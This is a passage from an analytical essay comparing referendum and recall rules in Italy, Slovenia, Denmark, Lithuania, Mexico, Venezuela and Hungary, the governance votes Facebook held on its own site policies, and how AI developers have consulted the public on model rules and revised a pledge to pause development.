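Organisers used to collect signatures at tables in the street, on paper forms that officials had to stamp beforehand. Italy began allowing people to sign online in 2021, and that September campaigners for the cannabis petition gathered 500,000 signatures in about a week. Since July 2024 the state has run its own free platform, which checks signatories against the national population register. To sign, people log in with a digital identity and select the petition, according to the instructions printed with *Contro la riforma Nordio serve anche la tua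 firma* (Stella, 2025), an interview with a constitutional lawyer opposed to the judicial reform.

The fifteen citizens passed 500,000 signatures in less than a month, over Christmas, with only a few tables in the street. They finished with about 548,000, of which the court counted about 546,000 as valid. This suggests that Italy has largely avoided the forgery that troubles Switzerland. Online signers are not a cross-section of voters, however. Di Florio reports that men outnumbered women and that people over 50 signed more than the young, who were slow to join at first.

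Collecting signatures therefore costs much less than it did, and much less than in California. In the model above, a lower cost lets citizens challenge laws that are only slightly out of line with what voters want. In Italy, the lower cost mostly helps proposals reach the ballot, because organisers of a repeal referendum still need more than 25 million people to take part, and online signing doesn't help persuade them.

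The senators behind the bill on admissibility review say that easier signature collection is already producing many more petitions. They also describe older proposals to raise the threshold to 800,000 signatures and lower the quorum to, for example, a majority of the turnout in the last general election. Making both changes would be a reasonable exchange. A threshold of 800,000 would be about 1.6 percent of the electorate, close to the share that 500,000 represented in 1948. After the 2022 election, the quorum would have been slightly above 30 percent, so the 35 supporters of repeal in the example would win even if all 25 opponents stayed home.

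The lower quorum would not have rescued many past votes. The 1999 vote would have met it easily, the June 2025 vote would have come very close, and the other failures since 1997 would still have failed. More people might have voted, though, if they had thought the result would count. Because Article 75 fixes both numbers, Parliament would have to amend the constitution to change them. Unless two-thirds of each house agreed, opponents could force a referendum on the amendment, but they could not win that one by staying home.

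## Slovenia and Denmark: vetoes for citizens and for opposition parties

Slovenian citizens can force a vote on a law that parliament has just passed. Unlike Italy, Slovenia sets no turnout quorum for this vote. Voters reject the law if most valid votes are No and those No votes come from at least a fifth of the electorate, which is called a rejection quorum. In Denmark, a third of the members of parliament, rather than citizens, can force such a vote.

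### The 2013 reform

Between December 2010 and March 2012, Slovenians voted on six laws and rejected all of them, including a pension reform. In 2013 parliament amended the constitution to make laws harder to reject by referendum. The Slovenian government's *Referendum, popular initiative and the European Citizens' Initiative* describes the changes.

The reform cut the number of those who could demand a vote on a law and left only voters, at least 40,000 of them. That is about 2.4 percent of the electorate, a higher share than in Switzerland or Italy. It barred votes on four kinds of law:

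- urgent measures for defence, security or recovery from natural disasters
- taxes, customs duties and the law that carries out the budget
- the ratification of treaties
- laws that correct a breach of the constitution

If parliament refuses to call a vote because it thinks a law falls under one of these bans, and the petitioners disagree, the Constitutional Court decides.

The reform also replaced votes to confirm a law with votes to reject it, and added the one-fifth rule. The results since 1994 in DVK's *Novinarska konferenca pred izvedbo glasovanja na zakonodajnem referendumu* (2025), a press briefing by the state election commission, allow a rough test of the rule's effect. Under the rule, four of the six laws would still have been rejected, since the No votes came to between 27 and 30 percent of the electorate. The other two, a broadcasting law in 2010 and a family code in 2012, would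 have survived.

Slovenia held ten votes on laws from 2014 to 2025, and No won a majority in six of them.

| Law | Turnout (%) | No, share of valid votes (%) | No, share of electorate (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives, June 2014 | 11.7 | 67.4 | 8 | Law stands |
| Marriage and family, December 2015 | 36.4 | 63.5 | 23 | Rejected |
| Second railway track, May 2018 | 15.0 | 50.1 | 7 | Law stands |
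| Water, July 2021 | 46.5 | 86.8 | 40 | Rejected |
| Artists' pensions, May 2025 | 26.0 | 92.5 | 24 | Rejected |
| Assisted dying, November 2025 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 22 | Rejected |

The quorum saved two laws that few people had bothered to vote on. A turnout quorum of 50 percent would have saved all six.

### Who gains by staying home

In the Italian example of 100 registered voters, 35 opposed a law and 25 supported it. Under Slovenia's rule, if all 60 vote, No wins by 35 to 25 and passes the quorum of 20, so the law is rejected. If the 25 supporters stay home, No wins by 35 to 0 and the law is still rejected. If 16 of the opponents stay home, only 19 vote No and the law stands. Opponents can therefore only hurt their own side by abstaining.

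Supporters of the law cannot save it just by staying home either, because Yes votes don't count toward the No side's quorum. But a boycott may work indirectly if it makes the referendum look unimportant. Suppose 22 people oppose a law and 18 support it. If they all vote, the law falls. If the supporters refuse to campaign or vote, and three opponents lose interest as a result, there are only 19 No votes, too few to meet the quorum, and the law survives. A boycott is risky because, if the opponents turn out anyway, the supporters have given up their chance of winning the majority.

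The May 2025 vote on a pension supplement for artists with exceptional achievements looks like a failed gamble of this kind. DVK's *Zapisnik o ugotovitvi izida glasovanja na zakonodajnem referendumu* (2025), the official record of the result, lists 404,214 No votes, well over the 338,259 the opponents needed, and 32,622 Yes votes. Fewer than 2 percent of the electorate voted Yes, though parliament had passed the law, so most of its supporters probably stayed home.

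As in Italy, the one-sided turnout weakened the secret ballot. More than nine in ten voters chose No, so anyone who knew that a person had voted could usually guess how. DVK's *Zapisnik 11. seje* (2025) records an election commission member's allegation that some polling officials had checked the registers during the vote and told political parties who had taken part.

Slovenia kept a turnout quorum for constitutional amendments. Thirty of the 90 deputies can demand a referendum on an amendment within seven days of its adoption. The amendment passes only if a majority of all registered voters take part, so opponents can still defeat it by not voting.

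### Assisted dying, asked twice

In April 2024 the Slovenian parliament called several consultative referendums, which do not bind it, for 9 June, the day of the European elections. The governing party, Prime Minister Robert Golob's Freedom Movement (Svoboda), had proposed the wording of one, which asked voters whether they favoured adopting a law to regulate the right to assistance in ending one's life voluntarily. DVK reports a Yes vote of 54.9 percent on a turnout of 41.4 percent.

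Slovenia's parliament passed an assisted dying law in July 2025. It would have let terminally ill patients of sound mind ask for help to die if their suffering was unbearable and they had exhausted all treatment. A campaign led by the conservative activist Aleš Primc, and backed by the Catholic Church and the right-wing opposition, collected about 46,000 signatures against it. The campaigners argued that the law violated the constitution's protection of human life and that the government should improve palliative care instead, according to JURIST's *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law in referendum* (2025). Supporters said the law respected people's dignity and their right to decide about their own lives.

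On 23 November 2025, 53.4 percent voted No. The opponents needed 339,205 No votes and got roughly 30,000 more than that. There is no minimum turnout, although Egger and Magni-Berton write that turnout was barely above the minimum needed. The law did not take effect, and Keystone-SDA's *Slovenians speak out against the legalization of euthanasia* (2025) reports that parliament could not vote on the matter again for a year.

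### Why the answers differed

Turnout alone does not explain the change, because it was almost the same both times. If the same people had voted, about one in twelve would have had to change sides, but different people may have voted. In 2024 many came to the polls for the European elections and answered the other questions while they were there. In 2025 nothing else was on the ballot, which probably favoured whichever side felt more strongly. The No vote grew from about 18 percent of the electorate, which would not have met the quorum, to about 22 percent.

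The campaigns also differed. In 2025 opponents had a particular law to attack and an organisation that had just collected tens of thousands of signatures. Slovenian American Times (2025) lists medical associations and legal experts among the opponents' supporters, and says that polls before the vote showed more than 54 percent in favour of legalisation. Polls had overstated support in 2024 too. According to STA's *Majority in favour of assisted dying* (2024), a poll two days before that vote projected 64 percent Yes among decided voters. The polls may therefore explain some of the surprise in 2025, since they seem to have undercounted opponents both times.

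The difference in wording is the most convincing explanation. The first question was about having a law of some kind, and the second was about putting one particular law into effect. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want assisted dying to be legal, but nine of them would accept only a stricter law than the one parliament writes. Without anyone changing their mind, the first vote would end 55 to 45 for Yes and the second 54 to 46 for No.

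Before the first vote, Slovenia's medical ethics commission (KME RS) raised this problem in its *Stališče Komisije Republike Slovenije za medicinsko etiko o referendumskem vprašanju* (2024). It complained that the question dealt only with a principle and did not mention the new role of doctors and nurses, so a Yes would give parliament advance consent to write whatever law it liked. The commission was not neutral, since it also opposed the bill, but it pointed out that parliament's own legal service had called the wording misleading and that a committee majority had adopted it anyway.

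So the way each vote was called probably affected the result by shaping the question. A governing party that calls a consultative vote can ask about a principle, which is easier to win, even when it already has a bill, while citizens who force a vote against a law can only ask about that law. The campaign and the date also changed, so one pair of votes cannot show how much of the swing came from the question.

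The 2024 vote may still have done some good, because it was evidence that a majority might accept some law. Parliament could have looked for a version that most voters would support. Instead, it mistakenly treated the vote as approval of a text that voters had not been asked about.

### Two votes that never happened

A parliament that can call a consultative referendum can also cancel it, as the Slovenian parliament did in the summer of 2025. After the NATO summit that June, Golob planned to raise defence spending by 0.2 percentage points a year until it reached 3 percent of GDP in 2030. The Left (Levica), a small party in his coalition that opposed NATO membership, proposed a consultative referendum on the increase. On 4 July parliament approved the proposal by 46 votes to 42 because the Social Democrats, the other junior coalition partner, and the conservative opposition voted for it. According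 to European Pravda's *Why Slovenia raised the question of quitting NATO* (2025), the wording almost guaranteed a No vote.

The same day, Golob announced his own consultative referendum on whether Slovenia should stay in NATO. He presented the choice as either staying and paying for it, or leaving. He was using this vote to make the referendum on defence spending too risky to hold, since his partners' voters might like lower spending much more than leaving NATO.

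A week later Golob called the defence question "ambiguous as well as misleading", according to the Slovenian government's *Due to an ambiguous and misleading referendum question, the Svoboda political party* (2025), and his party moved to annul the vote. The ethics commission had made much the same complaint about his own party's question a year earlier. On 18 July parliament cancelled the defence referendum by 44 votes to 7. Egger and Magni-Berton say that parliament annulled both referendums, while ANSA's *Slovenia cancels referendum on military spending and NATO* says that Golob's party had only proposed the NATO vote.

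None of the politicians involved seems to have wanted advice from voters. The Left wanted to block a policy it could not stop from inside the government, Golob wanted to make the Left back down, and the opposition probably wanted to split the coalition. Volt Slovenija's *A referendum on NATO membership* (2025), a statement by a small pro-European party, called the affair parliament's latest misuse of referendums. Parliament had also called and then cancelled a consultative vote on low-carbon electricity, planned for November 2024.

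It could not have cancelled the vote on assisted dying in this way, because the constitution obliges parliament to call a referendum on a law once 40,000 voters have validly demanded one, whether or not the governing parties still want it.

### Denmark gives the trigger to a parliamentary minority

An opposition party in Slovenia has to collect 40,000 signatures to force a binding vote on a law, while one in Denmark needs signatures from 60 of the 179 members of parliament, the Folketing. Section 42 of the Danish constitution, quoted in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, lets a third of the members demand a referendum in writing within three weekdays of a bill's final passage. The bill normally cannot receive royal assent, and so become law, until the deadline has passed or the vote has taken place.

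Denmark's constitution excludes several subjects from these referendums, including laws on treaties, unless a special Act puts them to a vote. Constitutional amendments have their own procedure. In an emergency a bill can become law at once, with any referendum held afterwards, according to the copy of the constitution published by TEPJF, Mexico's federal electoral court.

Danish voters reject a bill if a majority vote No and the No votes equal at least 30 percent of the electorate. This threshold is much harder to reach than Slovenia's, which is a fifth of the electorate. At a turnout of 60 percent, opponents need half the votes, but at 40 percent they need three-quarters. Of the four laws that Slovenians rejected between 2014 and 2025, only the water law would also have failed under the Danish rule.

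Opposition parties in the Folketing have hardly ever used this right, but it may still affect legislation. In the numerical example above, a government that expects a vote passes 80 instead of 90. A Danish government might do the same, since the opposition can easily demand a vote. The opposition would then have no reason to demand one, and the right would have changed the law without being used.

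The record would look the same if the right had no influence. The opposition may doubt that it can meet the 30 percent quorum, or it may expect to be in government soon and not want its rivals to force referendums on its own laws. Danish governments also usually lack a majority, so they have to negotiate with other parties to pass anything. By the time a law passes, few members outside the agreement may object enough to force a vote.

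The Swiss experience supports the bargaining theory only in part, because the Catholic conservatives had already defeated a series of laws by the time they got their seat in government. Danish opposition parties have almost no such record. Counting referendums cannot settle whether the theory holds in Denmark. Better evidence would be bills that Danish governments changed or dropped after a third of the members threatened a vote, or a difference between bills that the minority can challenge and bills on the excluded subjects.

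### Lithuania lets a minority propose

A quarter of the Lithuanian parliament, or 300,000 citizens, can force a constitutional referendum. In 2024, 60 of the 141 members used this right to propose lifting the constitution's ban on dual citizenship. Unlike a Danish minority, which challenges what the majority has passed, they both proposed the change and had the power to force a vote on it.

The approval quorum for this change was half of all registered voters, which made winning very difficult. On 12 May 2024, the day of the first round of the presidential election, 74.5 percent of those voting chose Yes, but the proposal failed because they made up only 43.4 percent of the electorate. A similar proposal had failed the same way in 2019, with 73 percent in favour.

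People who stayed home in Lithuania counted against the change, whereas in Slovenia and Denmark they count in favour of the law. Egger and Magni-Berton think Lithuania's quorum makes the constitution almost impossible to change on questions where the majority is not overwhelming. After the change was defeated, the leaders of parliament proposed an ordinary law that would let Lithuanians who are also citizens of EU or NATO countries keep their Lithuanian citizenship.

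## Mexico, Venezuela and Hungary: citizen triggers taken over or blocked by those in power

By law, citizens in Mexico, Venezuela and Hungary could force a vote, as Slovenians can. In Mexico in 2022, the president's supporters used this right on his behalf. In Venezuela in 2016, the electoral council and the courts stopped the president's opponents from using it. In Hungary that same year, a group of men blocked the door of the office where an opposition politician was trying to file a referendum question.

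The Mexican and Venezuelan cases concern recalls, in which voters decide whether an office-holder must leave before their term ends. Because the office-holder's powers are at stake, a president facing a recall is in the same position as a proposer in other referendums.

### Who collects: Mexico's recall vote

Andrés Manuel López Obrador promised a recall procedure in his 2018 presidential campaign, and Mexico added one to its constitution in December 2019. Article 35, as presented in the Supreme Court's *Escucha la Constitución*, requires the National Electoral Institute (INE) to call a vote on removing the president if 3 percent of registered voters ask for one. The petition must also reach 3 percent in each of at least 17 of the 32 states. Citizens can ask only once in a presidential term, in the three months after the third year ends. The vote is valid only if 40 percent of registered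 voters take part, and removal needs an absolute majority.

Neither the president nor Congress can request the vote, so on paper a president could not call a plebiscite on himself. This mattered with López Obrador, who liked popular votes. According to Brookings' *Populist and authoritarian referendums*, earlier consultations on his policies were poorly organised and had dismal turnout, yet his administration treated them as permission for controversial decisions.

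His supporters got round the rule by signing the petition themselves. Its registered promoters included associations called "Que siga la Democracia" (may democracy continue) and "Que siga el Presidente" (may the president continue), according to INE (2023). Calderón Aramburu (2022), in *Consulta de revocación de mandato México 2022*, describes a coordinated campaign, mostly by politicians, officials and sympathisers of the president's party, Morena, that asked people to sign for a "ratification" of his mandate. But the official form was a request to remove the president for loss of confidence, so many of those who signed were asking for the removal of a president they wanted to keep.

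INE's *Reporte final de firmas captadas en formatos físicos y app móvil* (2022) records 11.1 million signatures, about four times the 2.76 million needed. The institute stopped checking once it had matched 3.45 million to registered voters and 25 states had reached 3 percent. By then it had examined 4.4 million and found faults in 990,189, including more than 300,000 duplicates and almost 18,000 entries for people who had died. It also visited the homes of 850 people and estimated that only 72 to 78 percent of the signatures it had accepted were genuine. At that rate, the 3.45 million included 2.5 to 2.7 million genuine signatures, slightly fewer than required. With 6.7 million still unchecked, the petition would almost certainly have qualified, but the law attached no consequence to irregularities on this scale, so no one had to check whether it did.

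Congress, where Morena and its allies had a majority, did not fully fund the vote. The lower house cut the institute's budget request by 4.9 billion pesos, and the institute opened about 105,000 fewer polling stations than in the 2021 elections.

On 10 April 2022, 91.9 percent voted for López Obrador to stay and 6.4 percent to remove him. The federal electoral court declared the vote invalid because turnout was 17.8 percent (TEPJF, *Versión estenográfica de la Sesión Solemne*, 2022). The opposition called the vote a complete failure because of the turnout, while Morena called it a triumph (Sosa Vásquez, *La inédita consulta de revocación de mandato presidencial en México*, 2022). The result was a weak endorsement, since the 15.2 million votes for him were about half the number he had won in 2018.

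He also risked very little, because he would stay in office whether he won or the vote was invalid. Removing him would have required at least 37 million people to take part, and his opponents mostly stayed away. The constitution allowed only one such petition in his term, so anyone who seriously wanted him out had to campaign in the vote that his supporters had organised.

Article 35 requires citizens' signatures, but members of a governing party are citizens too, so their signatures count like anyone else's. A higher signature threshold would have made things worse, because it would have stopped people without a party long before it stopped an organisation that had recently won 30 million votes.

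A rule barring the office-holder's party and officials from collecting signatures, and voiding any they collected, might have closed the gap. Mexico had part of such a rule. The constitution bans the use of public money for collecting signatures, and the Supreme Court held that parties could not promote participation in the recall. Officials campaigned anyway. The electoral court treated the opening of a new airport during the campaign as government propaganda, and El Diario de Sonora's *Plan B electoral permitiría a Sheinbaum promover voto en revocación de mandato* (2026) reports that López Obrador and Claudia Sheinbaum, who then governed Mexico City, were sanctioned. The vote went ahead despite these measures.

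Voiding the signatures would have been a stronger remedy, but officials would have to work out which associations were really acting for the party, and the president's sincere supporters would lose a way to take part in politics. A president who faced a genuine recall could also send party workers to collect for the other side to get its signatures thrown out. Punishing the collectors while counting the signatures avoids that risk, though a party may decide that the fines are worth paying. It would be simpler to let opponents file their own petition later in the same term. This would not prevent a takeover, but it would make one less useful, though it might require a second national vote.

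Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor, proposed in 2026 to let presidents campaign in their own recall votes and to allow the vote to be held in 2027, on the same day as the congressional elections. There is a decent argument for the first change. Lorenzo Córdova, who headed the electoral institute in 2022, thought it absurd to forbid presidents to talk about a vote on their own record. But together the changes would have put the president on the ballot beside her party's candidates and made the recall even more like a plebiscite. The small Labour Party, a member of her coalition, refused to support the recall changes, and the Senate dropped them in March, as Infobae's *Aprueban Plan B en el Senado, pero frenan la revocación de mandato* (2026) reports. Any recall vote on Sheinbaum would now fall in 2028, according to El Universal's *Avalan en Senado Plan B de Sheinbaum, pero PT frena revocación*.

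The state of Veracruz, where Morena also governs, has made recalls harder to call. El Imparcial's *Rocío Nahle asegura que la revocación de mandato en Veracruz* (2026) reports that the state legislature raised the threshold for a recall vote on the governor from 3 to 10 percent. An opposition party, Movimiento Ciudadano, asked the Supreme Court in October to strike the change down, according to Diario de Yucatán's *Revocación de mandato en Veracruz* (2026). Veracruz can defend the change, which looks like self-protection, by citing a transitional article in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2021), Mexico's official gazette, that required the states to set the threshold at 10 percent or higher.

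### Who counts and approves: Venezuela's recall petition

Venezuela's constitution lets 20 percent of registered voters, about four million people in 2016, demand a recall once half of a president's term has passed. President Nicolás Maduro reached that point in January 2016, and an opposition coalition began a petition. The National Electoral Council (CNE) ran the process and made many of its rules.

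The council required a preliminary round, in which 1 percent of voters had to sign before the main collection could start. According to AS/COA's *Venezuela Update*, this round was based on a council resolution that people could read only in the council's archives in Caracas. The council also announced in 2016 that in both rounds the petition had to reach the required percentage in each of the 23 states and the capital district.

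The opposition collected the 1 percent in June. On 9 August the council's chairwoman, Tibisay Lucena, said the main round might take place in late October if the organisers met further conditions. The council later chose 26 to 28 October, which would have given organisers three days to collect four million signatures. That is about 1.3 million a day, whereas Swiss organisers challenging a law need about 500 a day.

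*Regional Elections Postponed* (2016) reports that Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal confirmed on 17 October that the 20 percent signature requirement applied in every state. Under this rule, a petition signed by 30 percent of voters nationwide would fail if only 19 percent signed in one thinly populated state. Mexico also requires support to be spread across states, but a petition there can fall short in 15 of them and still qualify.

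Three days later, criminal courts in several states annulled the 1 percent round there, almost simultaneously, alleging fraud. Venezuela Blog's *Suspension of Venezuela's Recall Process* names five states, while other accounts give four or six. The council suspended the main round the same day, saying it was abiding by the courts' decisions and would wait for "new judicial instructions", according to IBTimes UK's *Venezuela's electoral council suspends signature drive for referendum to remove President Maduro*. WOLA, a human rights organisation in Washington, objected that these courts had no authority over the council and that the constitution did not oblige it to obey them. The recall never took place.

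Some of the June signatures may well have been false, since large petitions usually contain bad ones, but an authority can strike those out and count the rest, as Mexico's institute did with almost a million. The Venezuelan courts instead threw out the whole round in their states, and the council then stopped the petition in every other state.

The delays had already greatly reduced what the opposition could win. If Venezuelans removed a president in the first four years of the six-year term, the country would hold a new presidential election. If they removed him later, the vice-president, whom the president appoints, would serve out the term. Maduro's fourth year ended on 10 January 2017. The council's rules put the vote 90 days after the main signature round, so signatures collected in late October meant a vote in late January. Caracas Chronicles' *Tibisay Drives a Stake Through the Heart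 of the 2016 Maduro Recall* (2016), a post on a blog critical of the government, pointed this out on the day of Lucena's announcement. From then on, opponents could at most expect to replace Maduro with his vice-president for two years.

The obvious remedy is a law that fixes every stage, threshold and deadline before anyone starts a petition, lets only one court review the petition, and moves it to the next stage automatically if the council misses a deadline. Some bad petitions would then get through, because officials acting in good faith may still run out of time to check millions of signatures. Fixed rules are also slow to adapt to new kinds of fraud.

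This probably would not have been enough in Venezuela. The constitution already set the 20 percent, and the Supreme Tribunal interpreted it as 20 percent in every state. The council also postponed December's elections for state governors and legislators until the following year, two days before it suspended the recall. The authorities were willing to put off votes that had nothing to do with petitions, so better petition rules could have offered only limited protection, and independent judges matter more.

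A more modest rule would let the date on which organisers filed the petition decide who succeeds a removed president. The council would then have gained nothing by pushing the vote past 10 January. The country might have to elect a president for less than two years, and opponents might file early with a weak case to secure the date. Those drawbacks seem small compared with letting the body that runs the timetable decide whether a recall leads to a new election. The rule would not have helped once the council refused to hold the vote at all.

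### Who controls the queue: Hungary's Sunday shopping question

In Hungary, 200,000 signatures collected within 120 days force parliament to call a referendum. Organisers need official approval for their question before they start collecting. In early 2016 the National Election Office would handle only one question on a given subject at a time. The rule had the sensible purpose of avoiding contradictory votes, but it also let whoever filed first block others on that subject.

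Viktor Orbán's government made most large shops close on Sundays from March 2015. About two-thirds of Hungarians opposed the law in Ipsos polls that March and December, according to The Orange Files' *Sunday Shop Closing*. The opposition Socialists tried repeatedly to get a referendum question approved. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, rejected three appeals, mainly on procedural grounds, and a Socialist leader complained that the judges now refused to let a proxy file a question, according to Daily News Hungary's *Kuria rejects referendum bids on Sunday shop closures*. Banning proxies makes it much easier to block a petition by stopping the one person who must file it.

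On 23 February 2016 the Socialist politician István Nyakó went to the election office to file a new question. His colleague Zoltán Lukács, quoted in Daily News Hungary's *Breaking news*, said that 15 to 20 men, "pumped up and bald", blocked the entrance. They delayed Nyakó long enough for Anikó Erdősi, the wife of a politician from Orbán's party, Fidesz, to file a rival question, in support of the Sunday closing, a few seconds before he filed his.

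The National Election Committee, which approves questions, accepted Erdősi's and refused Nyakó's. In early March the Kúria ruled that the incident had infringed Nyakó's rights, but it let the acceptance of Erdősi's question stand, so his was still blocked. On 6 April the court held that Erdősi's question could not count as the first one and that Nyakó had filed his lawfully, which allowed the Socialists to start collecting signatures. Daily News Hungary reported both rulings.

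They did not need to, because on 11 April the government announced that it would repeal the law, and parliament did so the next day. Antal Rogán, a minister, said the government had to take people's opinion into account. But polls had shown the same opinion for more than a year, and the difference now was that opponents could force a vote. The government was also preparing its own referendum, on European Union quotas for relocating migrants, and may not have wanted a popular opposition petition at the same time. Either way, the threat of a referendum had the effect that Matsusaka's indirect channel predicts, once a court had made the threat credible.

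The government's question moved faster at first. The government submitted it on 24 February, the day after the incident at the election office, and the committee approved it five days later, according to a judgment published by the legal database BAILII. The Kúria then examined legal challenges to the question and cleared it in May.

Parliament then closed the gap when it approved the quota referendum. It amended the law so that several initiatives on the same subject could go to the election office, as Daily News Hungary reports. Voters may now face rival questions and contradict themselves, for example by voting both to repeal a law and to keep it. A tie-break question like the one on Swiss ballots would settle that. A government could also use the new rule to file lookalike questions that split the signatures. If 300,000 people are ready to sign and half of them sign the wrong sheet by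 mistake, both petitions fall short of the required 200,000.

Hungary could instead have kept its limit of one question per subject and given the place to whichever proposal first collected a few thousand signatures. That would favour groups that already have volunteers, but a lead of a few seconds would no longer be enough. Letting people file online or by post would have cost almost nothing and would have prevented anyone from physically blocking Nyakó.

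## Facebook and the AI developers: companies that write their own rules for consulting people

From 2009 to 2012 Facebook's users could force a vote on changes to the site's policies, and they needed far less organisation than Hungary's Socialists did. If more than 7,000 people commented on a proposed change, Facebook had to put it to a vote, and the result was binding if at least 30 percent of active users voted. Facebook had written these rules itself, and in 2012 it proposed to abolish them.

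### Three votes

Early in 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use in a way that seemed to let it keep data that users had deleted. About 150,000 people joined a protest group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), a post by the American privacy organisation EPIC. Facebook restored the old terms, drafted two new documents to replace them and put the drafts to a vote. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised that this vote "and any future one" would bind the company if turnout reached 30 percent, as Computerworld's *In nod to users, Facebook opens vote on terms of service* reported.

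The system worked like a veto referendum, and users had to choose between complete versions of long documents.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share for Facebook's proposal | Votes needed to bind | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 74% | About 60 million | Adopted it |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 13% | About 270 million | Adopted it |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 12% | About 300 million | Adopted it |

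In 2009, when most voters agreed with the company, Facebook said it would ignore the turnout threshold "this time" and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012, when most voters disagreed, Facebook relied on the threshold to adopt its changes anyway, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. The threshold therefore didn't change what Facebook did in either vote, and only gave the company a reason to overrule users when they voted against it.

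### The vote that ended voting

In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end the votes. The same package changed its rules on sharing data with affiliated companies, and users could not vote on the two changes separately. The Daily Dot reported that the proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, almost three times the number needed to force a vote, and that users voted from 3 to 10 December. 589,141 people, or 88 percent of those who voted, wanted to keep the existing documents.

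Facebook adopted the new policies. Schrage (2012), Facebook's head of communications, explained the decision in *Our Site Governance Vote*. He pointed out that less than one percent of more than a billion users had voted, despite emails and notices in their news feeds. He also argued that the comments had been more useful than the vote because they had led the company to clarify its wording on affiliates and privacy controls.

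Schrage had a point about turnout. The 589,141 people who voted to keep the documents were about 0.06 percent of users, and nobody had chosen them to speak for the rest. But the figures don't show that the other users wanted the change. Most of them probably did not know or care about two long policy documents, and Facebook counted the non-voters in its favour.

The design made this outcome almost certain. The trigger was fixed at 7,000 comments but the quorum was a percentage of active users, so as Facebook grew from about 200 million users to about a billion, it became easier to force a vote and harder to make the result binding. The trigger required comments from one user in about 29,000 in 2009 and one in about 143,000 by the end of 2012, while the number of votes needed to bind the company rose from 60 million to 300 million. The quorum also depended on who counted as active. DW's *Facebook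 in the firing line* reports criticism that Facebook's definition did not necessarily require a person to visit its website.

Ted Ullyot, Facebook's general counsel, said in 2009 that the company would consider lowering the 30 percent turnout threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook's Terms and the Future*. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported this as a firm decision, but the threshold had not changed by 2012. All three votes would have fallen short of even a 1 percent threshold, which in December 2012 would have required 10 million votes, about fifteen times as many as users cast. Turnout was so low that Facebook did not have to persuade users to abstain, as opponents of repeal in Italy had to do with voters.

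Facebook followed its own procedure and asked users before taking away their vote, whereas the British government did not ask voters before Parliament repealed the referendum lock. But a rule that requires a vote on its own abolition, as the Irish one does, protects voters only if they can realistically win that vote. No vote came anywhere near Facebook's quorum, so its rule was about as easy to repeal as an ordinary company policy.

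In April 2009, researchers quoted by ITPro called the voting system "democracy theatre" and suspected that its purpose was to ward off criticism. That was harsh, since Facebook had just backed down, but it describes the 2012 votes well. The 150,000 users who protested in early 2009, when they had no right to vote, changed Facebook's plans the most.

### How AI developers have consulted the public

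A company can find out what people think without getting millions of them to vote. Facebook would have learned more about its users from a properly drawn sample of a thousand than from the 669,000 people who chose to vote. Developers of AI models have used such samples, which solves the problem of turnout but leaves the company free to decide whether to ask at all.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

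The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, Anthropic's term for the written principles it uses to train a model. They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in nine social categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its product, though it later added a principle on disability rights from the experiment.

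The organisers chose the date and the opening question. Participants had real influence over the content because they could write statements, which neither Facebook's users nor most referendum voters can do. But the researchers decided which statements to keep and how to word them, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

OpenAI gave participants less freedom. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec. For each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that researchers could see where the document differed from the participants'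 views.

They agreed about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. That figure may be too high, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could have pulled its reading of the document towards what people like.

Researchers and another AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that the participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether looser rules would make mass manipulation easier. OpenAI decided when to consult people, what to ask and how to use the answers.

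This is easier to defend than it may sound, because the participants judged single answers without seeing how one rule might conflict with another, and the company is responsible for harm its models cause. OpenAI published the data, which lets outsiders check its conclusions. It acknowledged that the questions it picked had shaped the answers and that a largely automated process might not have enough legitimacy. It also admitted that it had not shown participants the final changes. Doing so would have taken little effort and been useful, since people who dislike an answer may also dislike the new rule.

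OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback of this kind. But nobody outside OpenAI can require another round, set its subject or hold the company to the result. Both developers asked people how a model they had already decided to build should behave, not whether they should build a more capable model or give a model more authority.

### A promise to pause

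Anthropic has also made a commitment that is more like a mandatory referendum, though it involves no vote. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Early versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready. As with the British referendum lock, the company had committed itself in advance to a step that might later prove inconvenient.

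In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its influence over the technology. It promised instead to publish safety plans and reports on the risks of its models.

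The argument is serious, because a pause by one company might well make little difference to the danger. Critics answered that a voluntary promise is worth little if a company can withdraw it once keeping it becomes a burden. They are right about the pledge's design, whether or not Anthropic's decision was justified. A company with a comfortable lead gives up little by pausing, so the pledge mattered most in a close race, which is the case where Anthropic removed it.

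Anthropic also judges whether its models have reached a threshold, and its own board can change the policy. Crotty could take the Irish government to court, but a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has misjudged a threshold or should not have rewritten the policy has no such court to go to.

### Public buy-in without a measure

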